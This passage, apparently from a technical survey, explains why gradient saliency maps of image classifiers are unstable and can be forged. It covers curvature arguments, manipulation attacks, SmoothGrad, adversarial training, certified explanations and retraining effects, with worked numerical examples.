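where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. A linear model has no curvature. In the ripple function the second derivative is −10,000 sin(1000x). Near x = 0.00157 its size is about 10,000, so a move of just 0.0001 changes the gradient by about 1, which is as much as the overall slope.

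The approximation holds only over distances much shorter than the ripple. At x = 0 the second derivative is 0, so the approximation predicts no change in the gradient, but the gradient falls by 20 between x = 0 and x = 0.00314.

Ghorbani and colleagues use a model with a single curved unit, S = g(w·x), to explain why images are so vulnerable. Here w is a list of weights and w·x is the sum of each weight times its input. The derivation takes three steps:

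1. The gradient is g′(w·x) w, so each feature's score is its weight times a common factor.
2. The Hessian is g″(w·x) wwᵀ, so a change δ alters the gradient by g″(w·x)(w·δ) w.
3. Dividing the second result by the first gives the relative change in each feature's score, (w·δ) × g″(w·x)/g′(w·x).

Only w·δ depends on the perturbation. Suppose there are d inputs and every weight has size 1/√d, which gives w a length of 1. If an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every term is positive and w·δ is d × ε/√d = ε√d. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and w·δ is typically about ε, however many inputs there are. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and the square root of that is 388. In this model, a deliberate change therefore alters the gradient several hundred times as much as random noise of the same size, which explains much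 of why the searches beat random noise so easily.

But the single-unit model can't account for changes in the pattern of a map, because its formula multiplies every feature's score by the same factor and so keeps their proportions fixed. Ghorbani and colleagues rescaled each map so that its scores added up to 1, and after that rescaling this model's explanations would be perfectly stable. For the pattern to change, a network needs at least two units with different weights, and the perturbation has to change their relative contributions.

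The larger of two numbers is a good example, since a ReLU network can compute it exactly:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

At the point (1, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), which gives all the credit to the first feature. At (0.99, 1) the gradient is (0, 1), which gives all the credit to the second, even though the output is 1 at both points.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero within each piece and its gradient jumps at the boundaries between pieces. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore had to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, to run their searches. The altered images they found also changed the explanations of the original ReLU network.

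### Forging an explanation

Two years later, researchers in Berlin and Seoul turned the instability into a way of choosing the explanation in advance. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, took two photographs, for example a dog and a cat, and altered the dog until its explanation matched the cat's. They did this by minimising

‖h(x′) − hₜ‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

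where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, h(x′) the explanation of the altered image, hₜ the target explanation and g the network's output. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second keeps all the class probabilities where they were, and γ sets how much this counts.

A few hundred steps were usually enough. The researchers tested six methods, including gradient saliency, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, using 100 images for each method. The alterations were hardly visible, every altered image kept its original classification, and the network's output typically changed by around 0.001. The resulting explanations closely resembled the targets, one of which was a picture of the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". Similar attacks worked on three other networks.

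Dombrowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. All the inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is always perpendicular to that surface. If the surface is flat, the gradient points the same way all along it. If the surface bends, the gradient turns. On a circle of radius r, for instance, moving a short distance s turns the perpendicular by an angle of s/r, and 1/r is the circle's curvature. Their theorem extends this to networks built with softplus. If h is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and p and p₀ are two inputs on the same surface, then

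‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × distance(p, p₀) ≤ βC × distance(p, p₀)

Here λ is the largest curvature nearby, the distance is measured along the surface, C depends on the network's weights, and β sets how sharply softplus bends. As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the limit grows without bound. The function max(x₁, x₂) is an extreme case because the surface where it equals 1 has a right-angled corner at (1, 1), where the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

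This analysis suits the problem better than the single-unit model because it ignores the length of the gradient and follows only its direction. For the single-unit model it correctly gives zero, since those surfaces are flat. The theorem only limits how much an explanation can change, and the evidence that explanations do change this much comes from the experiments. If the surface is heavily folded, the path along it can be long even when the two images are nearly identical, so even moderate curvature may allow a large change.

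Forging an explanation requires access to the network and a deliberate search, and camera noise won't turn a dog's explanation into a cat's. Such an attack matters when whoever supplies the input stands to gain from a misleading explanation, or when an auditor relies on explanations of images that someone else selected.

### Where the speckle comes from

Gradient maps of ordinary networks also look noisy, with bright dots scattered over the object and the background. A map can look noisy and still be stable, though people often treat visual noise and instability as the same problem. For example, the gradient map of a linear model with random weights would look like television static but would be identical for every input.

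Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, list three earlier explanations of the speckle. The first is that the speckle is accurate because the network really does rely on scattered pixels. The second is that the gradient jumps meaninglessly at the boundaries between the network's linear pieces. The third is saturation, where important features get low scores because the output has levelled off, as in the one-variable model that Sundararajan and colleagues used to argue against gradient saliency. Kim and colleagues add a fourth explanation, that irrelevant features pass through the network's ReLU units unfiltered.

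Kim and colleagues tested whether the speckle in gradient maps faithfully reflects what the network uses. They covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels, which contained no information about the label, and trained a network on the result. The network's accuracy hardly changed, but its gradient maps still gave the patch nonzero scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be unfaithful.

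The experiment doesn't support that. A nonzero gradient means that the output changes when the pixel changes, which can be true even of a pixel that is useless for the task. The patch contains no information about the label, but the network may still respond to it. The paper's own hypothesis implies this, because a feature that nothing filters out can affect the output. The retraining test ROAR involves a similar confusion between what the data reveal and what the model uses. The patch experiment does show that a bright dot doesn't prove the pixel helped the network find the right answer.

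Two later papers seem to disagree about whether the speckle is real. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, call it an artefact and trace much of it to max-pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. The gradient then flows back to only one position in each block, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. The same pattern appeared in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it. The researchers also filtered the fine detail out of the gradient, and what remained predicted how the output would respond to a change in the input almost as accurately as the full gradient did.

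Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the fine detail in gradient maps reflects the network's actual reliance on sharp, rapid variation in the input. They trained networks that differed only in how sharply their version of ReLU bent, with ten random starts for each dataset. The sharper the bend, the more fine detail the gradient maps contained on average. On this view, an explanation that leaves out the detail describes a smoother network than the one that made the prediction.

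The two findings are compatible. Max-pooling and ReLU are part of the function the network computes, so a gradient that shows their effects is accurate about that function. But effects that appear before any training can't describe what the network learned, for the same reason that an explanation is suspect if it stays the same when the weights are randomised. And if the fine detail hardly improves predictions of the output, a reader who wants to know how the network responds to ordinary changes loses little by ignoring it. Mehrpanah and colleagues are right that removing this detail reduces faithfulness, but Muzellec and colleagues give some reason to think the reduction is often small.

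### Is the model or the explanation at fault?

Ghorbani and colleagues think the saliency maps changed because the network is fragile, not because the method is at fault. They point out that gradient saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity to tiny changes at one input, both before and after the perturbation.

"Fragile" here describes the explanations, since the predictions hardly changed. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changes the explanation fastest with the direction that changes the prediction fastest, and found that the two can be perpendicular. A small change to an image can therefore alter a network's gradients substantially while barely affecting its prediction.

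Dombrowski and colleagues object that the 2017 attacks preserved only the predicted class, so the network's output may have changed a good deal and the new map may have faithfully reflected that change. Ghorbani and colleagues say, however, that the network's confidence did not change significantly. Both could be right, because a network's raw scores can shift considerably while its top probability stays near 1.

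Dombrowski and colleagues removed this doubt by holding every output steady, but their result still doesn't show that the method is at fault. In the example of max(x₁, x₂), the output is the same at both points, and the gradient is right at both because the model returns a different feature at each. In their theorem, Dombrowski and colleagues also trace the change in the explanation to the shape of the network's function.

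So the gradient always gives the correct slope at a point, but the reader may want to know something else. For the ripple function, the table starts at x = 0 and compares the actual change in the output with two predictions, one from the gradient there and one from the overall slope.

| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted from the gradient, 11 | Predicted from the overall slope, 1 |
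|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.008 | 11 | 1 |

The gradient gives the better prediction for the two smallest changes but is badly wrong for the rest. If x were the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store would be 1/255, or about 0.004. A step of that size lowers the output by 0.003, while the gradient predicts a rise of 0.043. The gradient would correctly describe only changes too small for such a file to store. Real networks may not have ripples this fine, but the instability of their gradients suggests that something similar can happen.

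Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish debugging a model from understanding its subject matter, and the ripple matters differently for each purpose. An engineer debugging the model needs to know that the ripple exists, because an attacker could exploit it. Someone who wants to know how x relates to the outcome needs the slope of 1, which the ripple obscures. Gradient saliency serves neither of them very well. It gives the second reader the wrong number, and the engineer can't tell from a single gradient of 11 that there is a ripple at all. Only comparing gradients at neighbouring points reveals it, so for debugging, the instability is the useful finding.

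Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, suggest another way to separate the useful part of a gradient from the rest. Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic images occupy only a thin, curved region among them, called a manifold. From any real image, a few directions lead to other realistic images and the rest lead to unnatural ones. They propose that a gradient is meaningful only to the extent that it points along the realistic directions, which they measure by dividing the length of its component in those directions by its total length.

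Testing the idea requires a dataset whose realistic directions are known. The researchers trained a generator on handwritten digits and used it to make new ones by varying 10 numbers, so each 1,024-pixel image had 10 realistic directions. A random vector would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1. The gradients of a standard network averaged 0.31, which means only about a tenth of their squared length lay along realistic directions. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, the average rose to 0.68, or almost half of the squared length.

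A highly accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have meaningful gradients by this standard. Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier can make no errors while nearly half its gradients point entirely along realistic directions and nearly half point entirely away from them. They acknowledge that meeting the standard is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be meaningful, since one chosen at random from the realistic directions would pass despite having nothing to do with the model.

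This helps to explain why noise is so disruptive. Random noise moves an image almost entirely in unrealistic directions, where the training data give the network little guidance. But the proposal also changes what an explanation is for. Bordt and colleagues hold that a score with no meaningful relation to the data is not an explanation, even if the feature matters greatly to the model. A security researcher would disagree, because attackers use the unrealistic directions. The proposed standard also has no direct bearing on stability, since the gradients at two neighbouring images could both point along realistic directions and still differ.

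Adversarial training provides the best evidence about the cause of the instability, because it makes the gradients more stable without changing the explanation method. But it also lowered accuracy in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where ResNet-50 scored 75.6% on ImageNet with ordinary training and 56.3% with adversarial training.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, confirmed on three image datasets that adversarial training makes gradient maps steadier when noise is added to the input. But the maps became less stable by another measure, relative output stability, which divides the change in an explanation by the change in the network's output. Lower is better, and for gradient saliency it rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on pictures of clothing, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on a small subset of ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues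 interpret this to mean that the explanations vary while the output barely changes. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training makes the output change less, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result even if the explanation is no less steady than before. They tested only convolutional networks, so their results don't show whether the same training would steady the gradients of a vision transformer.

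Instability therefore doesn't make gradient explanations unfaithful. They report the derivative correctly, and the derivative changes because of the shape of the network's function. Other methods are unstable too. LIME was less stable than gradients in most of the direct comparisons, and the forgeries also worked on methods that don't use the plain gradient. But instability is a serious problem for how people use these maps. A doctor who sees a spot highlighted on a scan takes it to mean that the spot mattered to the diagnosis, and would expect the diagnosis to change if the spot looked different. A gradient supports that interpretation only if it stays roughly constant over a change of that size, and there is now good evidence that in ordinary networks the pixel-level detail often doesn't.

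There is better evidence for relying on the broad outline of a map, at least under random noise on convolutional networks. But even the outline is unsafe to rely on when the input may come from someone with a reason to deceive. In either case, a user can check the interpretation by changing the highlighted area by a realistic amount and comparing the network's response with what the gradient predicts.

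## Can gradient explanations be made stable without losing faithfulness?

Developers can make a gradient explanation more stable by smoothing the explanation, which means averaging the gradients at many points near the input, or by smoothing the model, which means changing the network so that its gradient varies less. Averaging leaves the predictions unchanged, but the result is no longer the slope at the input. If the network is changed instead, the gradient is exact for the new network, but that network is often less accurate than the original.

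### How SmoothGrad works

The best-known way to smooth an explanation comes from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*. They moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives swung widely. They concluded that the gradient at a single point means less than a local average, which SmoothGrad estimates as follows:

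1. Choose a noise level σ. Smilkov and colleagues found that 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well.
2. Make n copies of the image and add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
3. Compute the gradient for each copy.
4. Average the n gradients, pixel by pixel.

In symbols, with zᵢ for the noise in copy i:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × Σᵢ ∇f(x + zᵢ)

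SmoothGrad's maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies of each image. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye on 200 images and found them more coherent than those from gradient saliency or integrated gradients. Because the comparison was visual, it is evidence that the maps are plausible, not that they are faithful.

The average also has an exact mathematical meaning. Suppose someone blurs the model itself by averaging its output over the same noise:

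f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)]

SmoothGrad estimates E[∇f(x + z)], the average gradient over copies of the input x with random noise z added. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so this equals the gradient of f_σ(x) = E[f(x + z)], a blurred version of the model. SmoothGrad is therefore ordinary gradient saliency applied to f_σ, and *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) uses this fact to limit how fast SmoothGrad's maps can change. The identity requires averaging the signed gradients, so it does not apply to SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad.

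Blurring the ripple function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) leaves the linear term x unchanged and multiplies the height of the ripple by exp(−(1000σ)²/2), which is 0.011 for σ = 0.003. The last three columns of the table are for x = 0.

| Noise σ | Range of the derivative over all x | Derivative | Predicted change for a step of 0.0001 (actual: 0.0011) | Predicted change for a step of 0.1 (actual: 0.095) |
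|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | −9 to 11 | 11 | 0.0011 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | −5.07 to 7.07 | 7.07 | 0.0007 | 0.71 |
| 0.002 | −0.35 to 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.0002 | 0.24 |
| 0.003 | 0.89 to 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.0001 | 0.111 |

With σ = 0.003, the smoothed derivative is nearly the same everywhere. It misses the true slope of 11 at x = 0, so its prediction for the tiny step is wrong by a factor of ten. For the step of 0.1, its prediction is close, while the raw gradient's is far too large. The noise has to cover a good part of one ripple, which is about 0.006 long. At σ = 0.001 the noise is too narrow, and most of the instability remains.

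These figures assume an infinite number of copies. The averaged gradients range from −9 to 11, so with 50 copies the result typically differs from 1.11 by about 1, and reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take about 5,000 copies. SmoothGrad maps can therefore vary from run to run, as LIME's explanations do.

Noise can also push pixel values out of the valid range, for example below black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these invalid images.

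### Two theorems that seem to disagree

Yeh and colleagues proved two results about replacing an explanation with its weighted average over nearby inputs. SmoothGrad is the case where the explanation is the gradient and the weights follow a normal distribution.

Averaging an explanation over points around an input, as SmoothGrad does with gradients, gives a max-sensitivity no greater than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at those points. If the input moves by u, the averaged explanation changes by the average of the individual changes, and an average of vectors cannot be longer than the average of their lengths. The averaged explanation can still be less stable than the original at some inputs. In the middle of a linear piece of a ReLU network, a small move leaves the raw gradient unchanged but can change the SmoothGrad average, which includes gradients from neighbouring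 pieces.

The other result concerns infidelity, the mean squared gap between the output change that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs:

INFD(averaged explanation at x) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × (average INFD of the original explanation around x)

C₁ is small when the model's response to a given change varies little across the neighbourhood, relative to the original explanations' error in predicting that response. C₂ is the share of the squared error that remains after averaging, which is 1 if all the errors are the same and close to 0 if they cancel. The proof first averages the errors, which introduces C₂, and then accounts for the explanations being those of neighbouring points rather than of x, which introduces C₁.

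Smoothing is certain to help when C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.01, for example, C₂ has to be below 0.8. The paper's condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2, is too loose because the bound is meaningless once C₁ reaches ¼. The ripple function easily satisfies the stricter condition for steps of 0.1. Its output responds in nearly the same way everywhere, and the raw gradient's large errors in both directions cancel.

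Yeh and colleagues also give an example with two features, a and b, in which the output rises like a staircase. At (20, 11.9) the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which gives b no credit. At (20, 12.1) the output is 16.1 and the gradient is (0, 1), which gives b all the credit. Raising b from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The gradient at the starting point predicts no change, but averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which predicts the correct increase of 2.

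Their experiments on real networks, averaged over 50 images, were less clear-cut:

| Data and explanation | Max-sensitivity, before and after smoothing | Infidelity, before and after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient times input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient times input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |

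Smoothing greatly improved both measures only on the digits, though it didn't make either measure worse in any row. In the experiment where people had to tell whether a model was using a picture or its caption, smoothing the gradient raised their accuracy only from 47% to 50%, which is what guessing would give. More smoothing is not always better. As Yeh and colleagues averaged over a wider area on the digits, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

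Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that smoothing a model with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust, but that an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, and report that experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory. They say the argument holds for any model, but a linear model has no such trade-off, because its gradient is the same everywhere and smoothing doesn't change it.

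The two papers define faithfulness differently. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, point out that Tan and Tian's measure is equivalent to gradient matching if the changes to the input are Gaussian and the measure of similarity is Euclidean distance. Gradient matching scores an explanation E by its squared distance from the raw gradient:

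loss = ∫ ‖E(x) − ∇f(x)‖² dx

The raw gradient is perfectly faithful by this definition, so any smoothing that alters it must reduce faithfulness. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, likewise measure fidelity by the distance between the smoothed map and the original. They prove an upper limit on that distance that is proportional to σ.

Both results hold for the ripple function. At x = 0, smoothing with σ = 0.003 changes the derivative from 11 to 1.11, which makes the explanation much less faithful as measured by gradient matching. The same smoothing makes it much more faithful as measured by infidelity, because the squared error of the predicted change for a step of 0.1 falls from 1.01 to 0.0003.

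### Which changes is SmoothGrad faithful to?

The choice of noise level turns out to determine which changes SmoothGrad describes best. Suppose a tester measures infidelity with random changes I from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Minimising the squared error gives the best possible scores:

φ = E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))] / σ²

When I is normally distributed, E[I × g(I)] equals σ² times the average gradient of g. Applying this to the formula gives φ = E[∇f(x − I)], which is SmoothGrad with the same σ. No other list of scores predicts the model's response to noise of that size more accurately. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves the closely related result that SmoothGrad converges to the same scores as C-LIME, a version of LIME that fits its linear model to copies of the input with added Gaussian noise.

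SmoothGrad is less faithful than the raw gradient for very small input changes, but more faithful for changes the size of the noise it adds. Without the noise level, readers can't tell what size of change a SmoothGrad map describes.

Mehrpanah and colleagues object that methods like SmoothGrad replace the network with a smoother surrogate, and they measure the resulting "explanation gap". The surrogate is indeed a different function, but a list of scores can only describe a linear function. Every feature attribution of a nonlinear model is therefore a simplification, and the raw gradient is the one that is exact at a single point.

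A better objection is that most readers have changes other than Gaussian noise in mind. Adding noise to every pixel moves a photograph away from the realistic images that the network was trained on, so SmoothGrad may accurately describe how the network responds to noise. That could explain its poor result in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, though the test also has faults. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports similarly mixed results for another smoothing method, which slightly lowered the scores of some explanations on traditional faithfulness tests but raised them considerably on "robust" versions of the tests that the paper itself proposed.

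Tadesse and colleagues suggest setting the balance explicitly instead of adjusting σ and hoping for the best. Their method chooses the explanations that minimise a weighted sum of losses for faithfulness, stability and other properties. A simplified version with two neighbouring inputs shows how it works. Suppose their raw gradients are 11 and −9, and a and b are the scores to report:

loss = (a − 11)² + (b + 9)² + ρ(a − b)²

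With ρ = 0, the scores are the raw gradients. With ρ = 2 they are 3 and −1, and with ρ = 9.5 they are 1.5 and 0.5. The user can see how much each weight reduces faithfulness, which is an advantage over SmoothGrad, where changing the noise level can affect faithfulness and stability in unexpected ways. However, this version of the method measures faithfulness against the raw gradient, so every move towards the overall slope of 1 counts as a loss of faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues also consider defining faithfulness by how well the scores reproduce the model's output.

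### Changing the network

Explanations also become more stable if the network itself has less curvature. The simplest change is to replace ReLU with softplus, its smooth approximation. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed using softplus only to compute the explanation and keeping ReLU for the prediction. They proved that, for a single unit, using softplus has the same effect as averaging the gradient over a particular kind of noise, so the method is closely related to SmoothGrad.

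It therefore raises the same objection, that the explanation belongs to a different network. The function max(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) shows the difference. Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1, 0.99) and jumps to (0, 1) at (0.99, 1). Replacing the ReLU with a fairly gentle softplus (β = 10) reduces this jump, giving gradients of (0.525, 0.475) and (0.475, 0.525). But the softplus version returns 1.064 instead of 1 at both points, and it always mixes the two features, while the original returns one of them. If x₂ rises by 0.1 from (1, 0.99), the original output rises by 0.09, and the softplus gradient's prediction of 0.0475 is closer than the raw gradient's 0. If x₂ falls by 0.1 instead, the output stays the same, as the raw gradient predicts.

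The objection no longer applies if the smoothed network also makes the predictions. A developer can train with softplus from the start, or average the model's output over noisy copies of each input. Yeh and colleagues note that the gradient of the averaged model is SmoothGrad. The explanation is then both stable and faithful to the model in use, even when faithfulness is measured by gradient matching. Averaging requires many runs of the network for each prediction, however, and lowers accuracy if the noise is strong.

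Other remedies act during training. Weight decay penalises large weights. For a model with a single unit, f(x) = g(w·x), Bhusal and colleagues derive the limit

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|g″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

Halving the weights therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. But the gradient also shrinks, so the relative improvement is smaller. Real networks also have many units whose contributions can shift.

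A Hessian penalty targets curvature directly by adding the size of the second derivatives to the training loss. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the full Hessian matrix has 150,528² entries, or about 23 billion, so developers have to estimate its norm, for example from how much the gradient changes in a few directions. Low-curvature networks limit curvature by design, with smooth activations and caps on how much each layer can magnify its input.

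Adversarial training can reduce curvature as a side effect. Yeh and colleagues proved that if an attacker can move the input by up to ε, then

adversarial loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε × (average gradient size) + (ε²/2) × (average of the largest nearby curvature)

They infer that adversarial training in effect penalises the gradient and the curvature. The inequality alone doesn't prove this, because lowering its left side doesn't necessarily lower its right side. Their MNIST experiment is better evidence. Adversarial training reduced the max-sensitivity of gradient times input from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Infidelity may have fallen partly because a network trained this way responds less to any change in its input, which leaves smaller changes in output to predict.

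Adversarial training can also make explanations vary more relative to the output. Bhusal and colleagues tried to reduce this variation by adding a block near the start of the network. The block blurs the network's feature maps and adds the blurred maps back to the originals. The table shows the relative output stability of gradient saliency (lower is better) and accuracy on ordinary images.

| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
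|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | Accuracy | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette (a small subset of ImageNet) | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| | Accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Blurring recovered much of the loss on two datasets but almost none on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary network was still the most stable on all three by this measure. Accuracy fell by 10 points on two datasets and almost 30 on the third, which for most uses is too much to give up for a steadier map.

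### Stable predictions do not guarantee stable explanations

Tan and Tian also proved that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model automatically has robust explanations. This can't be true if "robust" means only that the predicted class is hard to change. For example, a classifier might predict "yes" when the ripple function is above 0.5. The ripple moves the function's output by at most 0.01, so tiny changes to x can flip the prediction only when x is within 0.01 of 0.5. Everywhere else the prediction is stable, yet the gradient swings between −9 and 11. Conversely, a linear model with very large weights has a perfectly stable gradient, but tiny changes to its input can flip its prediction.

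Ghorbani and colleagues found signs of the same separation in a real network, so a developer who has hardened a network against attacks on its predictions still needs to test its explanations.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, train networks to keep an explanation's top-ranked features stable, since people look at these most. They observe that most defences limit the distance between two explanations, while evaluators usually check whether the top k features stay the same. They measure the stability of the top features' ranking with "explanation thickness", and their training method, R2ET, maximises an approximation to it.

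A ranking of features can stay the same even if their scores change. Suppose two features have scores of 5 and 3, and the gap between them can shrink by at most 100 for each unit that the input moves. Their order cannot change if the input moves by less than 0.02. Training can extend this distance by reducing the network's curvature or by widening the gap. Widening the gap makes the network depend more heavily on its leading features. The stable ranking is therefore faithful to the new network, but it may provide little information about the network that ordinary training would have produced.

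### Guarantees by sampling

Experiments can show that an explanation is stable only under the changes tested. Two papers from 2025 offer statistical guarantees that extend beyond those changes, and both work with any feature attribution method, not only gradients.

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) considers explanations that select a set of features. The model first makes a prediction from those features alone, and the test is whether that prediction stays the same when up to r more features are revealed. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph from which a vision transformer predicted "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more parts changed the prediction to "coral reef".

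An older standard, hard stability, requires the prediction to survive every possible addition. Jin and colleagues' soft stability is the share of additions that it survives, which they call the stability rate. They estimate it by revealing random sets of extra features and counting how often the prediction stays the same. To get within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of samples has to be at least

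N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error to at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 runs of the model, and keeping it to at most 1 point takes 18,445. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the image or the network.

This guarantee takes little computation, but it covers how well a fixed explanation holds up as a sufficient reason for the prediction when the model sees more of the input, which is different from stability in the usual sense. It also relies on the model's response to partly hidden inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Even at a rate of 95%, one addition in 20 changes the prediction, and someone who wants to change it can look for that addition.

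Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for hard stability, which needs only 59 samples for ε = δ = 0.05 if all of them preserve the prediction. But the theorem, as they state it, guarantees only that a random addition will change the prediction at most 5% of the time. This is weaker than the definition of hard stability, which allows no changes.

Smoothing the model by averaging its predictions over inputs with random features hidden can improve the stability rate. If each feature stays visible with probability λ, the gap between the guaranteed rate and 100% is multiplied by λ. With λ = 0.5, a guaranteed rate of 60% would rise to 80%. Earlier methods needed heavy smoothing, which made the classifier much less accurate, but Jin and colleagues report that mild smoothing gives most of the benefit with little loss of accuracy. The improved rate applies to the smoothed classifier, so that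 classifier has to make the predictions too.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the explanation itself. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and compute an explanation for each noisy copy.
2. In each explanation, mark the top K% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
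3. Give a pixel whichever label it receives in more than a share τ of the copies, where τ is at least one half.
4. If neither label reaches that share, leave the pixel uncertified.

With high probability, the certified labels stay the same for every change to the image that is shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all colour values. Unlike a test with random noise, this covers deliberate attacks, provided they are small enough.

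The guarantee covers only very small changes to the image. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75 give a radius of about 0.1, enough to change about 665 of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 photograph by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. Ghorbani and colleagues disturbed gradient maps with changes of 8 such steps, which have a length of about 12 if they affect every value, or 120 times the radius. More noise would extend the guarantee, but the network also has to recognise the noisy copies, and it would fail to do so long before there was enough noise to cover those changes.

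The certificate applies to the voted map, not to the explanation the method gives for the clean image, and it discards the sizes of the scores. It also takes a lot of computation, because every noisy copy needs a complete explanation. This is manageable for a gradient but slow for a method such as RISE, which itself runs the network on many randomly masked images.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on five ImageNet networks. They measured how many of each map's pixels could be certified as stable. A map that never changed would get a perfect score on this measure, so they also tested whether the certified pixels fell on the right object and whether deleting them lowered the network's confidence. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE balanced the three measures best, ahead of gradient saliency and integrated gradients.

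## Do explanations stay the same when the model is retrained?

Anani and colleagues' certificates cover a single trained network, but developers regularly retrain their models. A retrained model can predict as well as the old one, but for different reasons.

Duplicated features are the simplest case. Suppose a lender's records contain each applicant's income twice, as identical features x₁ and x₂. One training run produces the model 2x₁ and another produces 2x₂. Each applicant gets the same score from both models, so no test on the lender's data can distinguish them. But their gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 2), so a faithful explanation ranks x₁ above x₂ for the first model and x₂ above x₁ for the second.

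Fel and colleagues retrained networks on different parts of a dataset and proposed two measures for comparing the networks' explanations. Both measures use two networks' explanations of an image that one of them wasn't trained on. The first, MeGe, is 1/(1 + the average distance between the two explanations), counting only images that both networks classify correctly. The second, ReCo, tests whether the explanations differ more when one of the networks is wrong. Some networks were built so that their output can't change by more than their input, and these did better on both measures with similar accuracy. Fel and colleagues conclude that a good score on a faithfulness test is not enough to make an explanation trustworthy.

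### The impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking can fully solve the problem of the two incomes. They study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of each feature's SHAP score across a dataset, and define three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
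- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model in the class.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.
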